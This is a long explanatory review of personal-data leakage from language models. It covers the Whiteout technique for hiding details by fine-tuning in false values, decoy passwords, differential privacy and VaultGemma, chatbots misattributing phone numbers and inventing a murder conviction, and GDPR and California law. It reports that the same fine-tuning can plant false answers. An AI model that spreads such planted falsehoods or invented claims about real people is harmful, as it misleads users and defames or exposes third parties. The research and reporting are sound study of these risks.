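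The main tests used six open models, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They covered 21 real public figures and 29 invented people. The researchers sent 100 queries about each detail. Before treatment, at least 88 per cent of the open models' replies disclosed the detail. Afterwards, no reply from any of the seven models did, even when the question described the person without naming them. For email and home addresses, a reply within four characters of the real value counted as a disclosure.

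Ten statements were enough even when the researchers had trained the model on the real detail 1,000 times. After 10,000 times, it took 100.

The evidence is much stronger for birth dates than for the other details. When a model gave varying or nonsensical email or home addresses, the researchers first trained it on invented ones so there was something to hide. GPT-4o-mini refused to give home addresses, so they tested it on four famous people's birthdays and the addresses of two public buildings. The results therefore show little about how well Whiteout hides a home address that a model learned from the web.

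Protecting one detail in GPT-4o-mini with Whiteout and testing the result cost about $0.14. After 500 requests, three small models lost at most three percentage points on any of three reasoning benchmarks. After five requests, the largest drop was five points, for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model.

Two forms of unlearning, which trains a model to be less likely to produce chosen text, also hid the details, as did training the model to refuse. All three did far more damage to the model than Whiteout. One unlearning method cut Gemma 3's score on an easy benchmark from 86 to 3 per cent. The comparison favours Whiteout somewhat, because the researchers did not include ordinary text in the unlearning training, which developers can do to preserve a model's other abilities.

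The same technique can plant false answers. Five statements were enough to make two of the models give a false address for the White House. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected that request and several others about well-known people and places.

### When a breach corpus still holds the real detail

Ha and colleagues assume that the real detail is no longer on the internet or in public records. That will often be untrue, because breach corpora cover so many people. Petra Quillfeather can ask a website to take down her address, but she can't recall every copy of a stolen file that contains it. Whiteout can't stop an attacker who has a copy from reading her address there.

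Whiteout helps more if the file is ambiguous. If it lists three addresses for Petra, an unprotected model might have given one of them. The protected model gives an address that doesn't exist, so the attacker still has three to choose from.

The attacker might instead compare the probabilities that the model gives to the three addresses. A membership inference test by Ha and colleagues suggests that this would fail. In three models, they compared each of five people's birth dates with 500 random values. Before treatment, the real dates scored higher than all the random values, and afterwards they scored about the same as the average random value. In a separate example, the probability of the right month fell from 99 to 0.14 per cent.

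This test is encouraging, but it covers only birth dates, and other work gives reasons for caution. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) finds that membership inference scores don't reliably predict which training examples an attacker can extract. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) reports that some models certified as having unlearned a text recovered it after light fine-tuning on loosely related public data. Ha and colleagues retrained a protected model on four people's real details, and it did not recover a fifth person's, but they don't report retraining it on ordinary public text.

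An attacker can also recognize many planted answers as false by running a postal check or looking up an email domain, which anyone can do. In terms of the earlier worked example, a planted email address has a u close to zero because genuine records should almost never contain it. A hallucinated address that happens to belong to a stranger would mislead the attacker more effectively, but it would also harm the stranger.

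Planted answers work better against someone who has only the model than against someone who can also check records. More than 80 per cent of replies matched the planted value exactly, so the false value would usually pass a consistency test.

Whiteout also protects only the detail and the model that it was applied to. The treated models still correctly answered questions about other facts concerning the same people. Anyone who downloaded a model's weights before the treatment still has the unprotected version.

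### Decoy passwords

Security researchers have previously tested planted falsehoods against attackers who have outside data. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed storing 19 false passwords, or honeywords, beside each user's real one. Websites normally store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who gets the file can often unscramble them. With honeywords, the thief would recover 20 passwords for each account without knowing which one works. A separate, secure server records only the position of the real password and raises an alarm if anyone tries to log in with a false one.

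With perfect decoys, the thief would pick the real password 5 per cent of the time. *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) tested four of the proposed ways of making decoys, using 104 million real passwords from past leaks.

| What the attacker uses | Real password picked on the first guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing, if the decoys are perfect | 5% |
| Basic knowledge of which passwords are popular | 29–33% |
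| Advanced statistical models of passwords | 34–49% |
| Personal data, such as the user's name and birthday | 57–68% |

Personal data helps distinguish real passwords from decoys because many people build their passwords from it. In the datasets that Wang and colleagues could match with personal details, 13 to 51 per cent of users had done so. Decoys made by random replacement lack that connection with the user, so they stand out to someone who knows the user's name or birthday.

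Planted addresses could have the same weakness. Whiteout combines common street names and house numbers with real city names. If a leaked record shows that Petra works in one city, a planted home address in a distant city will look doubtful even before the attacker checks whether it exists.

Honeywords can still be useful when the decoys are poor, because a wrong guess exposes the thief. Even a thief who picked the real password 68 per cent of the time would have only about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding every decoy across ten accounts. Juels and Rivest suggest that a 25 per cent chance of catching each guess could be enough to reveal that someone is exploiting a stolen file. A hallucinated detail alerts no one, because someone who compares model output with a stolen file does so on their own computer, where a wrong detail results only in a failed search.

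### Randomized response

Decoys work only if they look real. Randomized response, a survey technique, protects people even if everyone knows exactly how it works.

Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has cheated therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4.

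A "yes" multiplies the odds that the person has cheated by (3/4)/(1/4) = 3. If an attacker previously thought the chance was 1 per cent, the odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, and the chance becomes about 3 per cent. A "no" divides the odds by 3.

The researcher can still estimate what share of the group has cheated. If that share is q, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + q/2. If 300 people in 1,000 say "yes", the researcher estimates that 10 per cent have cheated.

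The limit of 3 holds whatever records the attacker has, provided those records don't reveal the coin tosses. But it limits only what the answer adds, and no amount of noise in the survey can remove what the attacker already knew. If the attacker had put the chance at 90 per cent from those records, a "yes" raises it to about 96 per cent.

Repeated questions weaken the protection if the person tosses new coins each time. Someone who has cheated and answers 20 times will say "yes" about 15 times and "no" about 5 times. These answers multiply the odds that the person cheated by 3¹⁵/3⁵ = 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which turns a 1 per cent suspicion into 99.8 per cent. Tossing once and always repeating the same answer prevents this.

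Whiteout's single planted value has the same advantage. Ordinary hallucinations often lack it because they vary, so a true answer that recurs stands out among them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy applies the same kind of limit to any calculation on a dataset. As Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, defines it, a randomized procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

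Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one record can therefore change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The coin-tossing survey has e^ε = 3, so its ε is about 1.1.

A statistician publishing a count, for example, can add random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, because one person changes the count by at most 1. If ε is 0.1, the published count will typically be off by about 10. An error of that size hardly matters for a count of 5,000 patients, but it hides whether any one patient is included.

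Each new answer weakens the protection. If a statistician answers k separate questions about the same people, the values of ε add up, so each answer needs k times as much noise to keep the total the same as for a single answer. Researchers call the permitted total a privacy budget.

Dwork developed this definition because a more ambitious goal turned out to be impossible. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone couldn't learn without it. In Dwork's counterexample, a woman keeps her height secret, but an attacker knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database reveals that average, the attacker learns her height, even if she isn't in the database.

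Dwork proves more generally that, for essentially any useful database, some auxiliary data reveals little by itself but exposes a secret when combined with the database's answers. Differential privacy therefore guarantees only that any given harm is about as likely to happen to a person whether or not the database includes their record. This guarantee holds against an attacker with a breach corpus, but it doesn't reduce the harm the corpus itself can do.

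It also doesn't cover what other people's records reveal, such as the naming rule behind Petra's work email address.

Details that appear in many records get much weaker protection. For c records, the limit on how much the probability of an output can change rises from a factor of e^ε to e^(cε). With ε = 2, the limit is about 7.4 for one record but about 485 million for ten, such as ten emails with the same signature, which is too high to protect anything in practice.

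### The limit that hallucination lacks

Suppose Petra's phone number appears in one training record. A model trained without that record has still learned the six digits that begin her employer's phone numbers, so it produces her full number by chance once in 10,000 replies. An ordinary model that has memorized the number might give it in half its replies, which is 5,000 times as often. The other half contain hallucinated numbers, but an attacker with a matching record can discard them.

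A model trained with differential privacy at ε = 2 could give the number in at most about 0.07 per cent of replies, roughly 7.4 times the rate of the model trained without her record. At that rate, a correct answer would be weak evidence that the record was in the training data.

| | Hallucination | Whiteout | Differentially private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Mostly people who are rare in the training data | People who ask | Everyone, for details in one or a few records |
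| Limit on what the output can reveal | None | None proved, but no disclosures in tests | e^ε for each record |
| Attacker has outside records | They can expose invented details | They can expose the planted value | The limit still holds |
| Attacker asks repeatedly | Real details may stand out | The planted value usually comes back | The limit still holds |

Repeated questions don't use up a trained model's privacy budget because the noise enters during training. Training a second model on the same records with fresh noise uses more of it. If an attacker has access to two such models, each with ε = 2, their combined ε is up to 4.

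### Language models trained with differential privacy

In ordinary training, each example changes the model's parameters a little. Differentially private training caps the size of each example's effect, combines the effects of a large batch of examples and adds random noise to the total. Larger batches make the noise smaller relative to the total but need much more computing power.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, then the largest open language model trained this way from the start. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model on batches of about 518,000 sequences, drawn from the same 13-trillion-token collection it had used for the larger Gemma 2 27B. The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion, which allows for cases where the limit fails. If an attacker thought there was a 1 per cent chance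 that a particular sequence was in the training data, the model's output could raise that to at most about 7 per cent.

The guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people. In *VaultGemma*, the post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. For a sequence that appears seven times, the formal limit is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, although most sources contributed each document fewer than three times.

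Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. All the ordinary Gemma models showed some memorization on this test. But Google chose the passages at random instead of looking for often-repeated ones.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on a similar mixture without differential privacy. Some of that difference may come from size, since Gemma 2 2B is about twice as large. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8 per cent. These results are consistent with VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee, which allows a model to learn text that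 appears in many sequences.

The researchers also sent VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two replies contained details that matched a real person on the web. They describe one of these replies, for which they confirmed the name, employer and email address, but only the country code of the phone number. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove memorization.

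The protection greatly reduces accuracy. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11 per cent, while the ordinary Gemma 3 1B scored 40 per cent. Google compared VaultGemma's overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Ha and colleagues think mainstream developers are unlikely to adopt the method because of its cost and its effects on accuracy and model size.

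Differentially private models also hallucinate more. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. On recent science topics, the supported share was 39.5 per cent for the differentially private VaultGemma and 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019 before any of those articles existed, scored 39.1 per cent.

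The method's protection comes from the noise, which limits how much the model learns from any one example. The extra false claims are a side effect, because the model produces plausible errors in place of what it didn't learn. Ramesh and colleagues also found that these models tend to repeat the same false claims, so a consistency test could mistake those claims for recalled facts.

A company could limit differential privacy to the fine-tuning of a model on its own files. This protects those files, but not personal details that the model memorized earlier. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on articles about AI products that didn't exist when it was first trained. The share of supported claims rose from 32.9 per cent to 37.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, it was 33.8 per cent with ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε = 8, so the model learned little or nothing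 about the new products. An ε of 16 is also a very weak formal guarantee, because it allows probabilities to change by a factor of almost 9 million.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. With enough noise to keep ε at 13 or lower, it learned none of the invented facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. Here the noise hid repeated facts far better than the formal limit for repeated records guarantees.

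VaultGemma reproduced some repeated passages despite its lower ε, probably because its very large batches diluted the noise. So ε alone doesn't show whether a model will reproduce a phone number that appears in hundreds of emails. To protect such a number, a company would need to count everything about one person as a single record. Sinha and McKenna recommend this when the data clearly shows which text belongs to which user.

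## Harm from wrong answers, and how data protection law treats them

A phone number that a model invents may belong to somebody else, even if the correct number stays hidden. The WhatsApp study described earlier suggests that invented numbers will fairly often belong to real people, including people who appear nowhere in the model's training data.

### Calls meant for somebody else

In August 2026 a woman messaged a 39-year-old Spanish engineer on WhatsApp to demand a refund from an online pharmacy he had no connection with. She sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his number as the pharmacy's (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *El extraño caso del hombre*). Another person wrote to him about a used mountain bike, and callers asked about an order of mangoes and where to take a car for cleaning.

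He received at least eight messages or calls between August and October. When he could trace the source, it was usually Gemini Flash. In one case, ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian man who was looking for work as a cook and wanted to contact a restaurant.

Some people who contacted the engineer exposed their own details. One woman, who thought she was writing to a clinic, described a gynaecological treatment she was considering. Her message came with her name and photograph.

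*'AI gave me your number'* (Cuthbertson, 2026) describes another case, in which a Reddit user received calls for over a month from strangers looking for a lawyer, a locksmith or a product designer. The callers said that Google's AI had given them the number. The user asked Google to block it and got no reply. Google told Cuthbertson that it has safeguards against showing personal content, reviews every removal request, and acts when it can verify that the content appeared and broke its policies.

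In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that a software developer in Israel had begun getting customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Guo also covered work by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva on how people can use chatbots to find personal information about others. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab described that research as ongoing in *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

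These cases show that the harm occurs, but not how often. Most people who get a single wrong-number call would never learn that a chatbot caused it, so the known victims are probably those whose numbers chatbots gave out repeatedly.

### Possible causes

A private number can end up in a chatbot's answer in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | What happens | What might stop it |
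|---|---|---|
| Memorization | The model reproduces a number it learned in training | Further training, or a filter on the output |
| Live search | The chatbot copies a number from a page it has just found | Taking down the page, or a filter |
| Misattribution | The chatbot gives a real number for the wrong person or business | Checking the name beside the number |
| Invention | The model makes up digits that happen to be somebody's number | Refusing to give a number without a source |

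Misattribution can occur together with memorization or live search, because the chatbot may learn or find a real number and then attach it to the wrong name.

Live search is often the easiest cause to recognize, because the page may still be online. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked several chatbots for Novak's phone number. ChatGPT gave an old address and a number that Novak had used for many years but no longer had. Novak thinks both came from a PDF of a 2016 public-records request to an American government agency. When Novak asked for another number, ChatGPT gave a real one that belonged to someone else with the same name.

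Grok, Claude and Perplexity refused to give Novak's number, and Gemini offered email addresses that Novak had already made public. But Gemini answered correctly when Novak asked who owned a number that Novak gives out freely. An attacker could check an extracted number by asking a chatbot that answers such questions, much as they could with a directory. This was an informal test by one journalist with a large public record, so it doesn't show how chatbots usually respond.

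Nobody has established the cause in the Spanish case. *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) reports that the engineer has had the number since 2021 and suspects it used to belong to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, considers it plausible that the assistants are retrieving numbers that some web pages associate with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have generated the number without drawing on any business record, because they produce some sequences of digits more often than others.

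Google also told the newspaper El País that hallucination was a possible cause, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing.

Chatbots are very unlikely to have invented this number purely at random. Suppose they invented a million Spanish mobile numbers in those three months, spread evenly over 100 million possibilities. Each number would come up 0.01 times on average, and the chance that at least one number came up eight times would be less than one in a trillion. Either the models tend to generate this number or they got it from some source.

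Both remaining explanations have gaps. An old listing for one company would explain calls meant for that company, but not calls for a pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop and a car wash. A directory or website template that repeated the number under many businesses would explain all of these calls, but the search found no such page. Such a page may have gone offline after the models' developers collected it.

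A tendency to produce certain digits would explain the variety of businesses. Gemini and ChatGPT would both need this tendency, which is possible even though different companies made them, since they probably trained on much of the same web text. The evidence about ChatGPT is also limited to a single contact. Google and OpenAI could narrow down the cause by asking their models for the numbers of many businesses with search switched off.

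Cuthbertson reports that criminals also post their own phone numbers in reviews and comments, labelled as an airline's reservations line, so that chatbots will pass them on. The chatbot may copy the page correctly, but the information on it is false. The victim is the caller, since the number's owner wants the calls.

### True family details beside an invented crime

A false answer can also harm the person it describes. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

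The man has said that "some think that there is no smoke without fire", the BBC reports in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The true details make that reaction more likely, because a neighbour who recognized them could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT meant this man and not a namesake, and might then believe the rest. An attacker who trusts a whole output because a leaked record confirms part of it makes the same mistake.

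The complaint doesn't establish whether the model learned the true details or guessed a plausible town and family.

noyb wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about the man. It also asks for a temporary restriction on the use of his data, and suggests a fine. noyb filed in Norway because it considers OpenAI's Irish office a sales operation with no real say over the model. By the end of June 2025, however, the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing, in about November 2026.

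An earlier noyb complaint, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, concerns inaccurate data and OpenAI's failure to give a person access to the data it held. noyb filed it in April 2024, and it was still pending 19 months later.

ChatGPT has gained web search since the man asked his question, and noyb accepts that this may make the false story less likely to return. But search doesn't prevent this kind of error. In 2026 Google's AI Mode, which writes answers to search queries, falsely stated that a German doctor had been convicted of a sexual offence. *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito* (Fabbretti, 2026) reports that it had attributed another person's crime to the doctor. A German court held Google responsible, and Fabbretti describes the ruling as the second in Germany to treat such text as Google's own statement.

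### The duty of accuracy

noyb's case rests on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which also applies in Norway. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organization that decides how to use the data must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, having regard to the purpose for which it uses them.

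False information about a real person can still be personal data under the GDPR, since otherwise the right to have inaccurate data corrected would make no sense. A developer can't avoid the law by showing that its model invented a detail about a named person. A made-up address may keep the person's real one private, but it may also breach the duty of accuracy. Reducing memorization does not resolve this conflict if the model fills the gaps with false claims, as the differentially private models described earlier tended to do.

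OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT's output may be inaccurate. noyb goes too far in treating this warning as an admission that OpenAI cannot comply with the duty of accuracy, because the law requires reasonable steps, not perfect accuracy. But the warning is still a weak defence because it doesn't correct any errors. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that warnings help users but do not satisfy the accuracy principle. It reasoned that users are likely to believe ChatGPT's output about people.

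What counts as reasonable depends on the system's purpose. A tool that writes fiction needs less factual accuracy than one that people use to look up a phone number. Developers offer general chatbots for both, so they can't easily rely on the looser standard when someone asks a factual question about a private person.

Developers also dispute how precisely they can correct a model. noyb's 2024 complaint concerned a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking other information about the person too. Whiteout suggests that changing a single detail is feasible, but it inserts a false value, which would be inaccurate data about the person.

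The wrong phone number relates to the Spanish engineer, and anyone who calls it reaches him, even though nobody asked the chatbots about him and they never named him. Petrini says the engineer can use his GDPR rights to ask Google and OpenAI to remove it. ClearNym, a company that sells data removal services, told Cuthbertson that victims cannot order an AI to forget such information. That overlooks the right to erasure in European law, though this right doesn't guarantee that a developer can or will remove the number.

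### Whether a model holds personal data

The GDPR can apply to a chatbot's answers, but it is less clear whether it also applies to a stored model that nobody is querying. If the model contains personal data, any company that keeps a copy needs a legal basis, and people may be able to demand that their data be erased from it. If it doesn't, the law still covers the training and the answers, but not the stored copy.

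In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. Its argument runs as follows:

- A model processes text as tokens and stores numbers that represent relationships between them, not records about people.
- A single token doesn't point to a particular person, unlike an internet address or another identifier that courts have treated as personal data.
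- An output that matches a real person is not conclusive evidence of storage, because a model can produce a match by coincidence.
- Attacks that extract training data may take too much effort to count as a realistic way to identify someone.

Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. In its view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. Developers still need a lawful basis for training on personal data.

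The argument about coincidence has some support, because Luo and colleagues' models completed email addresses they hadn't seen in training about as often as ones they had. But coincidence can't explain why the model in *The Secret Sharer* ranked a random number from its training text first among a billion possibilities.

The argument about tokens would also wrongly exclude compressed and encrypted files, which contain no readable names but can hold personal data if someone can recover it. The important question is therefore how easily someone can recover the data. Makhlouf and colleagues extracted hundreds of real email addresses by using blank email headers as prompts, which takes little effort, though an attacker would need outside records to tell the real addresses from the false ones.

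### Outside records and the means of identification

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the data holder or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, applied this test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. It issued the opinion in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The Board rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous, and told authorities to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

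- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

Authorities should consider the additional information that a person may have, and the time and money needed to get it. They should also consider how well the model resists known attacks, including membership inference and reconstruction of training data.

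Under this test, it is hard to argue that hallucination makes a model anonymous. The Board asks how likely it is that someone can obtain personal data, not what share of the output is true. By including additional information in the test, the Board also allows for an attacker who can tell a true detail from the false ones around it. This weakens the reply a developer could make, that nobody has obtained a detail if they can't tell it is true.

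Outside records play two legal roles here. If a model outputs a name with a phone number, the name may already identify the person, and a record only helps to confirm that the number is theirs. If the model outputs only a phone number, a record that lists its owner may make the person identifiable. The legal test of identifiability was designed mainly for the second case.

The EU's Court of Justice addressed that situation in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The agency could match the codes to names, but Deloitte didn't have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, found that the agency should have told people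 that Deloitte might receive their data.

The Court held that coded data may be personal data for an organization that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The agency's duty to inform people still depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments, and it could. The Court set aside a lower court's decision in the agency's favour and sent the case back.

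This reasoning suggests that a language model could hold personal data for one company but not for another. A developer that keeps the training set can look up whom a memorized phone number belongs to, while a small firm that downloads the model might have no means of doing so. But the developer can't rely on the small firm's inability to identify people. The Court has also held that when a holder makes data available to someone with reasonable means of identification, the data can become personal for both of them. A developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to everyone, including people with extensive records.

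It is less clear whether a stolen database counts as a reasonable means of identifying someone. In *Breyer v Germany*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the Court said that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. Read literally, this test would exclude breached data that a person can't lawfully use, which includes some of the records most useful to a criminal.

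A good argument against that reading is that the GDPR's test is what people are reasonably likely to do, and criminals do use stolen records. The Board's instruction to consider known attacks also suggests that authorities should take unlawful conduct into account. But neither *Breyer* nor *EDPS v SRB* concerned a language model, and neither settles how a court would treat an attacker who has a collection of breached data.

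Lawful public sources raise no such difficulty. In *OC v Commission* (2024), the Court considered an EU press release about a researcher suspected of fraud. The release didn't name her, but it gave details such as her nationality and the size of her grant, and a journalist worked out who she was. The Court found that a lower court was wrong to conclude that she was not identifiable. Someone could likewise use public registers and web pages to identify a person from a model's output, without any stolen data.

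### Proposed changes in Europe

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of the relative approach to the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed wording, information would not be personal data for an organization that could not identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could identify them.

That last part could matter a great deal for published models, because a company with neither the training data nor any outside records could argue that a model's weights are not personal data in its hands, even if it passes the model to people who have both. That argument would be harder for the original developer to make while it still held the training set.

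In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. They argued that it would go further than the Court's rulings and significantly narrow the meaning of personal data.

### California's approach

A 2024 California law, AB 1008, amended the state's consumer privacy act to state that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, such as compressed or encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information. The law has been in force since January 2025. Because its wording refers to what a system can output rather than how it stores text, Hamburg's argument about tokens would carry little weight in California.

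The information must still relate to a particular consumer or household, or be reasonably capable of being linked to one, directly or indirectly. A phone number alone can meet that standard if records connect it to its owner. It is unclear from the wording whether a model that invents a working number is "capable of outputting" personal information in the intended sense.

Other parts of the act limit what AB 1008 achieves. The act applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as one for annual revenue. It excludes publicly available information, including data lawfully made available from government records and information that a business reasonably believes the consumer made public. Much of what a model learns from the web could fall under that exclusion.

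The right to deletion covers personal information that a business collected from the consumer, which may not include details that a developer took from another website. The right to correction covers inaccurate personal information that a business maintains about a consumer. This right is a better fit for a false answer about a named person, provided a court accepts that a developer "maintains" something its model generates only on request.
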